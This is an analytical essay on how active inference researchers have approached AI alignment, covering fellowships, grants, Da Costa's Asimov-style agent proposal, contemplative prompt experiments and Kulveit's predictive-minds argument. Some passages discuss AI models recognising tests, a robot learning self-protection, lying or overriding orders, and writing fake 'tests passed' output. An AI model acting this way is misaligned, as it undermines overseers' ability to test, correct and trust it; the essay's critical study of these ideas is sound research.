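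Nora and Dusan quote a 2023 fellow who similarly learned that methods from computational neuroscience "don't import one-to-one" into interpretability, and that some may be useless there. The fellow still thought that one approach, which studies the geometry of activity across whole populations of neurons, was promising for artificial networks.

The 2023 report describes fellows' careers more positively. It mentions fellows who went on to teach university courses on AI safety, joined other safety organisations or became PIBBSS affiliates, and an assistant professor of law who moved into alignment, but again it gives no total. By 2026 the fellowship had over 73 alumni, and PIBBSS names Anthropic, Google, Oxford, Harvard and the UK AI Security Institute among the places they have gone. This list shows where fellows can go, but not how likely they are to go there. The two retrospectives cover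 38 people, so about half of the alumni were in later cohorts.

The fellowship also led to contacts with people outside it. Its alumni helped organise an alignment workshop at the 2023 conference on artificial life, a field that studies lifelike behaviour in computer programs and robots. Baltieri co-organised that conference, although his CV doesn't connect him with the workshop.

### How many fellows came from active inference?

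Nobody has published a count of the fellows who had a background in active inference. About four of the 20 fellows in 2022 came from neuroscience or computational cognitive science. The count could be higher than four, because another five were philosophers, and philosophers also write about predictive processing. For 2023, Nora and Dusan describe each fellow's project, and none of the descriptions mentions active inference, predictive processing or the free energy principle. But the descriptions cover only that summer's work, and someone with a doctorate in active inference could have spent the summer testing language models.

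PIBBSS knew about the connection, and in its first retrospective it suggested predictive processing as a possible subject for a future workshop. No project in 2023 mentioned active inference, so researchers from that field were probably a small minority, but the record doesn't rule out a few in each cohort.

### The Alignment Project grants

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project might have attracted active inference researchers who did not want to change jobs. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute invited 101 full proposals and funded 60, in fields including mathematics, economics and cognitive science.

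It describes three of the winning projects. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is developing an AI that judges how reliable its information is and has as little agency as possible. A group led by economists at Yale and MIT is studying how rules and incentives could control AI systems. Two researchers at Stanford are trying to make the results of training more predictable.

Universities and institutes have announced others. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes one project on how training can produce a misaligned system and another on what data an AI would need to reflect people's honest preferences. ELLIS Institute (2026) announced a grant for research into whether AI models can tell when they are being tested. This is directly relevant to *AI in a vat*, because a simulated test is of limited use if the AI recognises it and behaves differently.

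None of these six descriptions mentions active inference, but six is a small sample. If exactly one of the 60 grants had gone to an active inference researcher, a random selection of six would miss it nine times out of ten. These six were also not selected at random, because the institute picked three of them to show the range of the work.

This route may also have narrowed. When the UK AI Security Institute announced the grants, it said that applications for another round would open in the summer. It has since said that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

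### A shared department and different skills

Millidge, Baltieri and Rosas have all worked at Sussex. Buckley supervised Baltieri's doctorate, worked with Millidge in 2020 and commented on the paper by Rosas and colleagues. Baltieri's CV also lists him as director of machine learning at VERSES, the active inference company that Millidge advised. Three careers linked by one department can't establish a general pattern, and they may mainly reflect the fact that Sussex taught active inference alongside machine learning and control theory.

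Millidge and Baltieri also both criticised the free energy principle in print before they left their academic posts. In 2021, while Baltieri was at RIKEN, he and three co-authors published *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, about the boundary that the theory draws between an agent and its surroundings. He remained interested in the subject afterwards. In October 2023 he was still giving talks about the paper, and that same month he spoke to alignment researchers about the free energy principle.

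The three used different skills after changing field. Millidge's alignment jobs required linear algebra and a knowledge of transformers. Baltieri's first job at Araya also drew on machine learning. He had already written active inference programs at RIKEN and Nested Minds with PyTorch and JAX, which are also used to train neural networks. His knowledge of agents became central to his job only after he stopped working on language models, and by then he was expressing it in another branch of mathematics. Rosas kept his posts, which made the change easier in practice, and applied the mathematics of complex systems to a question about testing AI.

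This fits what PIBBSS found with its fellows. People can take a theory of agents into conceptual research on alignment fairly directly, but work on today's AI systems depends much more on knowing machine learning. A student who learned active inference by programming it would already have some of that knowledge, while one who learned it through philosophy or brain imaging would probably have to start from scratch.

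## Which active inference researchers took up alignment without changing field?

Lancelot Da Costa, Ruben Laukkonen and Shamil Chandaria have applied active inference to alignment, but there is no record of any of them taking an alignment job. Da Costa worked at VERSES, the active inference company that Millidge had advised. VERSES gave up its AI work in June 2026, so researchers lost one of the few places where they could build AI while still working on active inference.

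### Da Costa's mathematics of caution

*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) sets out a plan for AI that would understand what people want. Its co-authors include Friston and researchers who worked at Charles University in Prague, at Oxford and at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. Da Costa, a mathematician, had earlier studied when active inference maximises reward. He did some of the work for the paper during research stays with Yoshua Bengio and Bernhard Schölkopf, both prominent machine learning researchers.

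Most of the paper is about structure learning, or working out from data what hidden causes exist and how they affect each other. This relates to alignment because, in active inference, an agent's model of the world contains its preferences. An AI that learned a person's model would therefore also learn what that person wanted, and could act accordingly.

The AI also needs a measure of how well the person is doing. Da Costa and his co-authors define it as:

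well-being = log P(d), and harm = −log P(d)

Here d is the person's data and P(d) is the probability her own model assigns to them. Harm is therefore the same quantity as surprise. An event she gave a probability of 0.9 does her 0.1 units of harm, and one she gave a probability of 0.01 does her 4.6.

This works well for body temperature, but less well for someone who expects a miserable week and gets one, because by the formula she is doing fine. An unexpected inheritance would also count as harm. A supporter could reply that "expecting" something in active inference includes wanting it. But then the AI has to separate what she wants from what she only predicts, even though a single probability covers both. The paper supports the definition by noting that other active inference researchers use it, and that simulated groups of animals built on it reproduce some known behaviour.

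To turn this into a rule for action, the researchers borrow the First Law of Robotics from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov. It forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. Their version scores each possible action by its expected free energy, where lower is better:

G = KL[P(h|a,d) || P\*(h|d)] + E[−log P(o|h,d)]

Here h is the person's harm, a is the robot's action, o is what the robot will observe, and d is the robot's data so far. P(h|a,d) is how much harm the robot predicts if it takes the action. P\* is the distribution of harm the robot's designers prefer, which gives high probability to low harm. The first term, risk, measures how far the prediction is from the preference, and the second is the ambiguity of what the robot would observe.

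Suppose a care robot has to get a man with a sore hip out of bed. Harm is either low or high, and the designers have set the preferred probability of high harm at 1 per cent. Ambiguity is the same for every plan.

| Plan | Chance of high harm | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lift him at once | 20% | 0.429 |
| Ask where it hurts, then lift | 2% | 0.004 |
| Wait for a nurse with a hoist | 0% | 0.010 |

The robot asks before it lifts, the cautious behaviour Da Costa and colleagues want. But it also prefers asking and lifting to waiting for the nurse, although waiting is completely safe. This happens because risk is a divergence objective, in Millidge's terms. The designers allowed a 1 per cent chance of high harm, and the robot treats that as a target to match. If they lowered the figure to one in a million, waiting would be the best plan by a wide margin. The robot's caution therefore depends on the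 distribution the designers choose as well as on the formula.

The researchers expect the ambiguity term to make a robot curious about people, so that it asks questions when it is unsure how they are, but the term alone would not ensure this. It penalises unreliable evidence, such as a blurred view of a person's face. A robot that turned to a blank wall would see the same thing whatever happened to that person, so its ambiguity would be zero, and something else in the design would have to make it look at them.

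### What the robot would learn for itself

Asimov's other two laws require a robot to obey orders and to protect its own existence, as long as this doesn't conflict with the laws above them. Da Costa and his co-authors think a robot could learn both from the First Law. Disobedience tends to cause harm as they define it, so the robot would learn to obey. It can't prevent harm if someone destroys it, so it would also learn to protect itself.

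Many alignment researchers would find this alarming, because a standard worry in their field is that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. The robot is supposed to give way when protecting itself would harm people, but the robot itself judges what harms them. The paper concedes that a benevolent robot might lie. It also concedes that the robot would do what it thought best for people even against their explicit orders, and suggests limiting what such robots can do until they understand people well enough.

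Active inference suggests another danger. A woman at her desk who expects tea can get rid of her prediction error by reaching for the tea or by ceasing to expect it. A robot told to minimise her surprise could likewise bring her what she wants or teach her to expect less, and the second may be easier.

Because the robot relies on the person's own model, it plans only as far ahead as it estimates the person does. A robot looking after a toddler would barely plan beyond the next few hours. Da Costa and his co-authors recognise this problem, and expect it to shrink when the robot serves several people, since it would then use the longest of their planning horizons. The robot could combine their interests by treating harm to each person equally and independently, but the researchers say this is an ethical choice and leave it open.

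No experiment has tested this proposal. It needs an agent that can represent other agents whose models differ from its own, and the researchers say nobody has developed one yet. As evidence for the earlier part of their plan, they cite AXIOM, a working system that learned to play arcade games within 10,000 steps, far fewer than deep reinforcement learning needs. That is a good result for structure learning, but arcade games don't require a player to work out what someone else wants.

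The paper cites Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, the two best-known books on the dangers of advanced AI. It also cites technical research on the incentives that a task gives an AI, on deception and on avoiding unwanted side effects. Its review of this work is only three paragraphs long, but it connects specific ideas. For instance, others analyse incentives using causal diagrams that people now draw by hand, and the researchers suggest that an AI could learn these diagrams.

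They allow that an AI could be aligned with people without understanding them. The bacteria in a person's gut, for example, are mostly aligned with that person and presumably have no theory of mind. The researchers therefore also propose studying "free-energy equilibria", in which each member of a group is doing as well as it can given what the others do. The concept generalises the Nash equilibrium of game theory to agents with limited reasoning. Studying these equilibria would be closer to the work on economics and institutions that alignment funders already support.

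### Laukkonen, Chandaria and the contemplative prompts

Laukkonen and Chandaria came to alignment from predictive accounts of meditation. In 2024 they and Friston published a theory of consciousness based on active inference. The following year, with other colleagues, they wrote *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also known as *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*. They propose to build four ideas, mostly Buddhist, into AI systems:

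- mindfulness, or monitoring one's own thinking
- emptiness, or holding beliefs and goals lightly
- non-duality, or not dividing self sharply from others
- boundless care, or concern for all suffering

Emptiness translates most directly into active inference. An agent that holds its prior beliefs less firmly gives more weight to new evidence. Laukkonen and his co-authors think this would stop an AI from fixing on one goal and pursuing it regardless. But an AI that is less committed to all its goals will also be less committed to not hurting anyone.

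To test the ideas, they gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 100 requests from AILuminate, a benchmark of potentially harmful prompts about subjects such as self-harm, hate speech and defamation. They gave the model each request seven times, once unchanged and six times with contemplative instructions added. GPT-4o also scored the answers out of 100.

| Instructions added | Mean score | Gain | Do they mention harm, suffering or well-being? |
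|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 | – | No |
| Emptiness | 64.7 | 5.2 | No |
| Prior relaxation | 68.9 | 9.4 | Yes |
| Mindfulness | 69.4 | 10.0 | Yes |
| Non-duality | 71.3 | 11.8 | Yes |
| Boundless care | 71.6 | 12.2 | Yes |
| All four ideas | 74.7 | 15.3 | Yes |

Combining all four ideas produced a large gain of nearly one standard deviation. Every gain was statistically significant except the one for emptiness (p = 0.19). But the analysis treated the seven sets of answers as if they came from different requests. A paired test, which compares answers to the same request, might well have detected the smaller gain for emptiness too.

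It is much less clear that the contemplative ideas produced the gains. The only control was the unchanged request, so the experiment can't separate the effect of Buddhist principles from that of a plain instruction to think about harm before answering. The last column suggests that the plain instruction might account for much of the gains. "Prior relaxation", for example, is a structured form of emptiness, but it also has the model list possible harms and ethical considerations. Its gain was almost twice that of emptiness alone. A secular prompt of the same length would be an obvious control to add.

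The marking scheme also favoured the contemplative answers. "Wisdom depth", "empathetic tone" and "constructive guidance" made up 40 per cent of the score, and the model was more or less instructed to show these qualities. A rise of 38 points on those three criteria would produce the whole gain of 15.3 without making any answer safer. One of the paper's sample answers shows how this could happen. When a user asked how to manipulate his girlfriend into staying, the unmodified model refused and gave sensible advice, which the researchers describe as somewhat clinical. The contemplative model also refused, but more warmly. When another user asked how to impugn someone's character, the unmodified model gave some help and the contemplative one redirected the user. That is a real difference in safety, and it would be useful to know how many of the 100 requests were like it.

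*Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* also reports that the prompts increased cooperation by over seven standard deviations in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. An effect that large usually means the model behaved almost identically every time within each condition. If the prompts resembled those in the main experiment, they told the model that self and other are not fundamentally separate, which is close to telling it to cooperate.

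The researchers call these tests a pilot. They did not use active inference in them, but they plan to use it in future systems. They suggest that an AI could have a global model that monitors all its other processes, estimates how far each one can be trusted and reconfigures them when necessary. This might keep any single process from committing the whole system to a narrow goal. They took the idea from the 2024 theory of consciousness and have not yet built it into an AI.

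Laukkonen and Chandaria have therefore taken up alignment's questions, as Da Costa has. Listing both fields as interests would be weaker evidence of such a move. A researcher who joined the Chandar Lab in May 2026 lists both, but their doctorate was on gravitational lensing, followed by a postdoc in computer science. They did not train in active inference and then take up alignment, though they may later connect the two fields.

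### VERSES as an employer

For several years, researchers could work on AI at VERSES while still doing active inference. In *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, a 2022 white paper presenting the company's aims, Friston, Ramstead and colleagues argued that intelligence in nature grows by combining smaller intelligences, as cells make up an animal and people make up a society. They wanted to build AI the same way, as a network of people and machines that share parts of their models of the world, instead of adding more data and layers to one large model.

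All 20 authors give VERSES as an affiliation, and 13 of them, including Buckley at Sussex, also list a university or research institute. Most of them could therefore work on AI without giving up an academic post or active inference. VERSES also funded university research. The Buckley Lab lists on its research team Miguel de Llanza Varona, a Sussex doctoral student whose work on the free energy principle and predictive coding was funded by the company.

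The paper lists Millidge under VERSES and Oxford, although he had left both by the time it came out in December 2022. It gives people's affiliations from when they contributed, so the list can't show who stayed.

Alexander Tschantz, who had worked with Millidge at Sussex, kept building active inference agents after Millidge left for Zyphra. VERSES is the only affiliation he lists on the white paper, and he later helped develop AXIOM with Buckley and Friston. The two had much the same training, so that can't explain why only Tschantz stayed with the theory. He could stay because VERSES was willing to pay for active inference work, but Millidge had worked there too and left.

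In November 2025, VERSES AI announced staff cuts along with a financing deal (*VERSES Announces Financing Agreement with a Notional Value of CAD$14 Million*, 2025). In January it cut its workforce again, by about half, according to Stockwatch's *Verses AI slashes work force in half* (2026). Between the two announcements its share price fell from C$4.86 to C$1.45. In February both founders, Gabriel René and Dan Mapes, resigned for what VERSES AI (2026) called personal reasons, and the interim chief executive said the company would look for revenue in financial services.

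In April 2026, VERSES AI still had a customer for active inference. *VERSES® Expands Commercial Relationship with Major Global Investment Firm* (2026) describes a causal model of financial markets that the company had built to help an investment firm allocate its assets. The firm had extended its contract to assess how well the models worked in practice. On 18 June, VERSES AI (2026) announced that it was discontinuing its AI operations. The chief financial officer and the interim chief executive resigned before the end of the month. In July, VERSES AI (2026) said it was looking for financing or a deal, but might not find one that would let it continue operating.

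The end of VERSES is weak evidence about whether active inference works, because a company can fail by spending too much or selling too little. It matters more for the researchers, who now have to find posts in universities, in ordinary machine learning or perhaps in alignment. The laboratory behind AXIOM, where they worked, was the most likely place for someone to build the agents that Da Costa's alignment proposal requires. There is no public record yet of where most of the researchers have gone. If several join alignment organisations in the next year or two, their employer's collapse would explain this at least as well as a change of mind about the theory.

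### Innocenti, who was disappointed and stayed

Francesco Innocenti has not taken up alignment, but he is a useful comparison because he continued working on his subject after reaching a negative result about it. He studied psychology and cognitive neuroscience at Goldsmiths in London, then did a doctorate in Buckley's group at Sussex. In *PhD Reflections*, he says he wanted to know whether predictive coding could train large neural networks as well as backpropagation does. After three years he concluded that it could not, at least on today's hardware.

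Backpropagation sends an input through the network only once before it adjusts the weights. In a predictive coding network, the activity of the units first settles over many small steps, until the prediction errors between layers are as low as they will go, and then the weights change. Millidge co-wrote a 2024 paper from Bogacz's group at Oxford claiming that this settling has several benefits, including faster training of deep networks.

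Innocenti and his colleagues found that this is partly true. A deep network whose weights start near zero is at a saddle point, a flat part of the error landscape where only some directions lead down. The more layers the network has, the flatter this area is and the harder it is for training to escape. Settling removes this problem. They proved that in linear networks, the total prediction error left after settling equals the ordinary error divided by a factor that depends on the weights.

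A chain with one unit per layer shows why that helps. If every weight is w, and both the input and the correct output are 1, a chain of H layers has:

ordinary error = ½(1 − w^H)²

settled error = ordinary error / (1 + w² + w⁴ + … + w^(2H−2))

When all the weights are zero, both errors are 0.5. The table shows how much each error falls when the weights rise to 0.1.

| Layers | Fall in ordinary error | Fall in settled error |
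|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.005 |

In a ten-layer network, backpropagation has almost no slope to follow, while predictive coding has nearly as much as it had with five layers. Innocenti calls this the coolest result of his doctorate and thinks it may suggest how a brain could cope with a difficult learning problem.

It did not make predictive coding faster in practice. Engineers already avoid such saddle points with better starting weights and training procedures, and with "residual" connections that let signals skip layers. His theory predicted a speed-up only for networks without these improvements. It also explained the faster training that the Oxford group had reported, which he attributes to the unrealistically narrow networks in the group's experiments.

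A more basic obstacle was that nobody could train predictive coding networks of more than about ten layers, even on toy tasks. Innocenti's group found two causes. As networks grew deeper, the settling became slower and less reliable, and the signal tended to vanish or explode on its first pass through the network. A signal that shrinks by a tenth at each layer loses over 99.99 per cent of its strength after 100 layers. The group could not solve both problems at once, so they stabilised only the first pass. This was enough to train networks of more than 100 layers to recognise handwritten digits, with little tuning and competitive accuracy. Settings they chose for a 16-layer network also worked for one with 128 layers.

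These were simple tasks, and Innocenti says larger datasets and transformers still need testing. But he doesn't think such tests will decide the matter. Settling takes many steps, each depending on the one before, whereas the graphics chips used for AI are fast because they do many calculations at once. He thinks predictive coding needs hardware that settles physically, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl.

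Innocenti then joined Bogacz's group, having spent much of his doctorate qualifying its claim about faster training. He says he has no regrets, because he answered the question he had set himself and learned how to do research. He does not mention alignment in his reflections or explicitly say why he chose the post. However, he came to predictive coding because he found backpropagation implausible as an account of the brain, and a poor result on graphics chips does not undermine that interest.

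Millidge left the same group after a similar disappointment, but Innocenti stayed in the field, so disappointment alone can't explain Millidge's move. They also drew different practical lessons from it. Millidge came to look to technology companies for breakthroughs, whereas Innocenti decided that the algorithm needed a different kind of computer. Innocenti was also writing soon after submitting his thesis, at the start of a new job in the field, when few people would say they had chosen the wrong subject.

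## What did Jan Kulveit bring from active inference into alignment?

Unlike Millidge, Jan Kulveit was already working on alignment when he began to use active inference. He used the theory to argue that a language model is nearly an agent, and would become one if it could learn from the effects of its own output. AI systems now work for hours with tools and receive the results of their actions, so we can compare his prediction with what has happened. But developers have also used rewards to train these systems to act, which makes the comparison harder.

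### From physics to alignment

Kulveit trained as a physicist at Charles University in Prague. His diploma thesis, *Nucleation of quantum dots* (2010), and his doctoral thesis, *Nucleation in complex systems* (2019), are both about how a new phase begins to form, as when the first ice crystals appear in water. The doctoral thesis moves from impurities in crystals to abstract networks. In one part, Kulveit simulated a new phase forming on a surface and found that it could form much more easily on an uneven surface with the same average surface energy. Neither thesis involves brains or AI, but the work gave him practice in figuring out how systems of many interacting parts behave, which became the subject of his alignment research.

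Jan Kulveit was a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where he worked on alignment and existential risk, according to his biography from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. After leaving, he started the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague with Tomáš Gavenčiak, who later worked with Da Costa on the 2024 alignment proposal. The group opened in 2022 as part of a small interdisciplinary centre at Charles University, with a non-profit alongside it so that it could pay competitive salaries.

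Kulveit has adopted active inference without taking a job in the field. His forum profile lists it as one of four research interests. His institute, the Center for Theoretical Study, names it in *Natural and artificial intelligence* as one of the group's methods, along with machine learning, information theory and ecology.

### Goals that look like beliefs

Kulveit was writing about active inference by December 2018, nine months before he defended his doctorate, in the forum post *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*. He warned readers that he had no formal training in cognitive neuroscience. He had learned about predictive processing from a book, some articles and a few talks.

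The post is about value learning, in which an AI works out what people want, often by watching what they do. This requires separating a person's wishes from her beliefs, which Kulveit doubted could be done cleanly. Suppose a student is so sure she will fail an exam that she stops revising. In active inference, her behaviour could be a way of making her prediction come true. An AI that assumed people act on their wishes might conclude that she wanted to fail.

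Active inference researchers usually explain where goals come from by assuming "fixed priors", expectations that experience can't revise. A woman keeps expecting a body temperature of about 37°C however cold she gets, so the prediction error remains until she warms up. Kulveit later told Filan he suspects that evolution had to fix only a few such expectations, by connecting the brain's predictive machinery to older circuits that already regulated the body, and that learning could supply the rest. The woman learns, for instance, to expect to be wearing a jacket in the cold, and this expectation leads her to pick one up on her way out.

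In 2018 Kulveit added the idea that parts of the mind can conflict. One part might track hunger and another social status, each signalling an error when its variable is off target. If these parts compete, the person as a whole may not maximise any single utility function. An AI could then ask the person carefully chosen questions to bring out whichever part gave the answer the AI preferred.

A reader who broadly agreed with these conclusions didn't think active inference supported them. The reader pointed out that some versions of the theory reproduce ordinary utility maximisation exactly, so the theory alone can't predict that people will fail to maximise utility. The reader also thought the theory would handle curiosity badly, because an agent that only wanted accurate predictions would eventually try to get rid of anything new, whereas people often seek out novelty.

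Kulveit replied that he was 95 per cent confident in predictive processing as an account of perception, but only 60 per cent confident in active inference as a basic design of the mind. He put the probability that Friston's explanation of goals was complete at 10 per cent, and the probability of his own hypothesis about competing parts at 80 per cent. He based his case for active inference on its theoretical beauty and on what he called vague introspective evidence. Given these estimates, his worries about value learning could be right even if the theory that had suggested them was wrong.

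The same pattern continued in his group, the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, whose agenda did not mention active inference when it launched. The group's main theoretical aim was to describe agents made of other agents, such as a company and its employees. Game theory handles relations between equals well, but Kulveit and his colleagues knew of no comparable mathematics for a cult that makes its members less able to act for themselves. By 2024 he was hopeful that such mathematics could start from active inference, but he did not claim to have it.

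### A language model as half of an agent

Kulveit returned to the theory in 2023 because of a popular idea in alignment. In the forum post "Simulators", the pseudonymous writer janus had described a language model as a simulator, which can play out many characters without being any of them. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, similarly treated language models as predictors of the world. They hoped that developers could use such models safely by carefully choosing what the models predict, though they also warned of potentially fatal problems. Kulveit told Filan he worried that some people had begun to base safety ideas on the assumption that a model would remain a pure predictor.

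He answered with a forum post, *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* (2023), and a workshop paper, *Predictive Minds* (2023). The post's ideas are mostly his, but a colleague did most of the writing. His co-authors on the paper were Clem von Stengel, from his own group, and Roman Leventov, who also wrote separately about active inference and alignment.

The argument begins by describing language models in the terms of active inference. A simulator is what neuroscientists call a generative model. The next token in the training text corresponds to a sensory input, and the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicted that token, corresponds to prediction error. Training is then a kind of perception, which is half of what an active inference agent does.

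The translation offers an explanation of why language models make things up. Kulveit and colleagues ask the reader to imagine perceiving the world only by overhearing conversations, with the speakers, the place and the year changing every few minutes. A sentence about a woman drawing her sword might come from a history, a fantasy novel or someone playing a video game. A listener predicting the next words would need to take all three seriously, and would have no fixed point of view from which to tell which one was real. One should expect a system that has learned this way to make some things up.

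A language model also acts, because people publish its words, follow the plans in them, pass them to other software and pick up ideas from them. Giovanni Pezzulo and other active inference researchers had argued that living things learn what matters to them through purposeful contact with the world, whereas a language model does not. Kulveit and colleagues consider this a difference of degree. A model has no body, but its text changes the world, and some of those changes end up in the text that later models learn from.

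What the model lacks is a quick way to perceive what it has done. If a woman moves her hand, she sees it move at once. In 2023, developers trained a new base model about once a year, and very little of what the previous one had done found its way back. The paper lists three ways in which this loop might close, from the loosest to the tightest:

- A model's text appears on the internet, and developers train the next model on it.
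- Developers use people's conversations with a model to fine-tune its later versions.
- A model keeps learning while people use it, with its own words and their replies as the training signal.

Kulveit and colleagues expected developers to push in this direction because customers would pay for a model that adapts quickly and can work independently.

### What closing the loop should do

Kulveit made two predictions. The first is that a model would become more self-aware, in the practical sense of knowing which part of the world it is. Imagine someone who can see only the feeds from dozens of security cameras, and who appears on one of them. She could look for a person with her hair colour, but it would be quicker to wave and see who waves on screen. A system that never acts can't find itself this way, and has little need for a concept of itself as a cause. Filan objected that she could also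 find herself without moving, by looking for the desk with all the monitors on it. Kulveit agreed that this can work but thought it slower and less reliable.

The other prediction is that a model would start to reduce prediction error by changing the world. Kulveit's example is a model that finds a good way to explain a formula. Many people learn the explanation from it and repeat it in papers and blogs, so it appears often in the next model's training data. In an invented example, suppose people choose between two explanations, A and B, and the model gives A a probability of 90 per cent. Its average prediction error is the average of −ln(probability) over what people write.

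| Situation | People who use A | Model's expectation of A | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 90% | 0.98 |
| The model learns from people | 60% | 60% | 0.67 |
| People learn from the model | 90% | 90% | 0.33 |

Changing what people write reduces prediction error more than changing the model does, because people's writing becomes less varied. Kulveit stresses that the model doesn't need to want anything for this to happen. Training strengthens whatever calculations predict the new text well, and some of them predict it well because earlier models helped produce it.

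However, this mechanism has a gap, because training rewards the model for predicting A, not for causing it. Training would strengthen the calculation that predicts A just as much if a popular textbook had spread the explanation. Calculations that spread their own output do have an initial advantage, but that falls short of a model learning to influence people because doing so reduces its errors.

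In the post, Kulveit said he was confident that models affect the world and moderately confident about the broken loop, and he marked the consequences of closing it as speculative. The workshop paper omits these confidence levels and says that, according to active inference, closing the loop would "naturally cause LLMs to become more agentic".

### Replies from both sides

Alexander Tschantz, Millidge's former colleague at Sussex, replied under the post as alec_tschantz. He thought the loop was in one sense already closed. A model's context window, the text it can see at one time, is both what it observes and what it acts on, and the environment is whoever else writes there. If a model is writing a history of tools and someone keeps inserting unlikely words, the model will steer the text back towards something more probable. If the insertions are all about bronze, it will instead move its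 story to the Bronze Age. Tschantz thought the probabilities a model gives to different texts could already count as its desires.

He added a caveat, which has since become more important, that an animal normally has to change its surroundings to change what it senses, while a language model writes directly into its own input. If it expects to see the words "all tests passed", it can write them. Filan raised a similar problem about people, asking why someone who expects to be holding a cup doesn't just look at a picture of her hand holding one. Kulveit answered that convincing pictures like this are rare, and that people might fall for them more often if they were easy to make. A model that takes in only text can very easily write the equivalent. Tschantz pointed out that some of a model's actions do go through the environment, such as asking a user a question to get an answer.

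Kulveit accepted much of this in his interview with Filan. He agreed that the loop is closed while a model is running, but compared the result to a short-term memory that never gets stored. Most of a model's knowledge comes from pre-training, in which it only takes in text, and he guessed that it would be hard for a model to acquire a deep understanding of cause and effect afterwards.

The alignment researcher janus replied that they had not known about active inference or predictive processing when they wrote "Simulators", but had since merged these ideas with their own. They were less sure where an active inference agent's goals come from. Evolution explains why an animal behaves as if it expects things to go well for it, but a language model has no evolutionary history. They thought that if a model began to act purely to reduce prediction error, it would make the world more predictable,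 but not necessarily better for people. They suggested biasing the model towards expecting everything to turn out well by human standards, but admitted that specifying this would still require solving the whole alignment problem.

Kulveit proposed that a helpful agent should care about a person's predictions coming true and also have a fixed expectation that she will like the result. The second condition usefully adds to Da Costa's definition of harm as surprise, because it rules out giving someone a miserable week just because she expects one.

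This exchange supports Kulveit's 2024 remark to Filan that much of what alignment writers had said about simulators and predictors repeated existing ideas from neuroscience under new names. We know that janus, at least, arrived at these ideas independently. Because of this overlap, Kulveit's translation alone added little to what alignment researchers already believed about how models learn from text. His own contribution was to combine it with active inference's account of action and conclude that a pure predictor would not stay one for long.

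### Has the loop closed?

An AI agent that writes software can run its program, read the error message, change the code and run it again. The error message comes from the computer, so the agent can't remove the error by writing a better result in its own context. This is a closed loop between action and perception, and it is tighter than the loop in the conversations Tschantz had in mind.

But it does not meet the workshop paper's standard, which also requires that what a model does after its release shape the training of later models. Kulveit and colleagues already knew in 2023 about models that could search the web, and about training in which a model's actions affect its reward, and they counted both as only a minimal version of the loop.

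That standard seems stricter than active inference requires. According to the forum post itself, the theory makes no basic distinction between training and use, since a brain does both at once. Many developers now train models by reinforcement learning on tasks with tools, so a model's weights already change in response to what its actions achieve. It should make no difference to the model whether this happens before or after release. If so, the loop has closed further than the paper's definition suggests, though only for part of the training.

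The loops that run through released models are harder to judge. Model-written text is now common on the web and no filter will catch all of it, so the loosest of the three loops is almost certainly operating. As an early sign of it, Kulveit told Filan that models from other companies often called themselves ChatGPT because their training data contained so much about it. The problem seems to have lasted, since a March 2026 forum post that links to his is titled "Some models don't identify with their official name". Developers close the loop when they fine-tune on conversations. An agent that keeps notes between sessions comes closer to continuous learning, but the notes don't change its weights.

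The mistaken names are poor evidence for growing self-awareness. They show that models learn about AI systems from text, and that this can lead a model to misidentify itself. A model that identifies itself correctly may have worked out which system it is from the effects of its actions, or its developer may have told it.

### Prediction error or reward

Even a completely closed loop would not show that models act in order to reduce prediction error. A software agent that fixes a bug could be described as expecting the tests to pass and changing the code until they do, or as doing what it was rewarded for in training. The distinction matters because the workshop paper predicts that a drive to change the world will arise from prediction alone, "without intentional effort to make the models more agent-like". Developers have made that effort on a large scale, using rewards, so the agents of 2025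 and 2026 are roughly what one would expect whether or not Kulveit was right.

Kulveit told Filan that the equations of active inference and reinforcement learning are compatible, and that his preference for active inference as a description might be a matter of taste. His best argument for it is that pre-training involves no reward, so reinforcement learning explains little about the stage at which a model acquires most of its knowledge. He describes fine-tuning as an attempt to hold some of the model's beliefs fixed, so that it predicts what a helpful assistant would say and then says it. Filan replied that people can undo safety training on a very large model for under a hundred dollars, which would be strange if the training had installed anything as deep as an animal's expectation of warmth. Kulveit agreed that it is much shallower, because an animal builds its whole model of the world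 around its fixed priors, whereas developers add theirs at the end of training.

In August 2025, Kulveit announced a study in the journal *PNAS* in which AI assistants chose between consumer products, between academic papers and between films, using summaries of each. The assistants consistently preferred the ones that a language model had summarised. If assistants make more and more of people's choices, this preference would encourage everyone to write like a language model, and later models would find the world's text easier to predict. But the study found a bias in choosing between existing texts, which an assistant can have without any tendency to steer towards a more predictable world. This bias could produce the feedback Kulveit described without any model having learned to exploit it.

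A better test would separate what is rewarding from what is predictable. Suppose an agent can watch one of two feeds. The first shows a fair coin toss and gives 1 point each time. The second always shows heads and gives 0.9 points.

| What the agent does | Coin-toss feed | Constant feed | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward | 1.0 | 0.9 | Coin toss |
| Minimises prediction error | 0.69 | 0 | Constant |
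| Follows active inference, with preferences set by the rewards | Preferred | Less preferred | Coin toss |

Only an agent that simply minimises prediction error chooses the constant feed. An active inference agent whose preferences are taken from the rewards makes the same choice as a reinforcement learning agent, as expected from Millidge's work on converting one theory into the other. The experiment therefore could not distinguish between the two theories in general, but it could test Kulveit's narrower claim about what prediction alone will produce.

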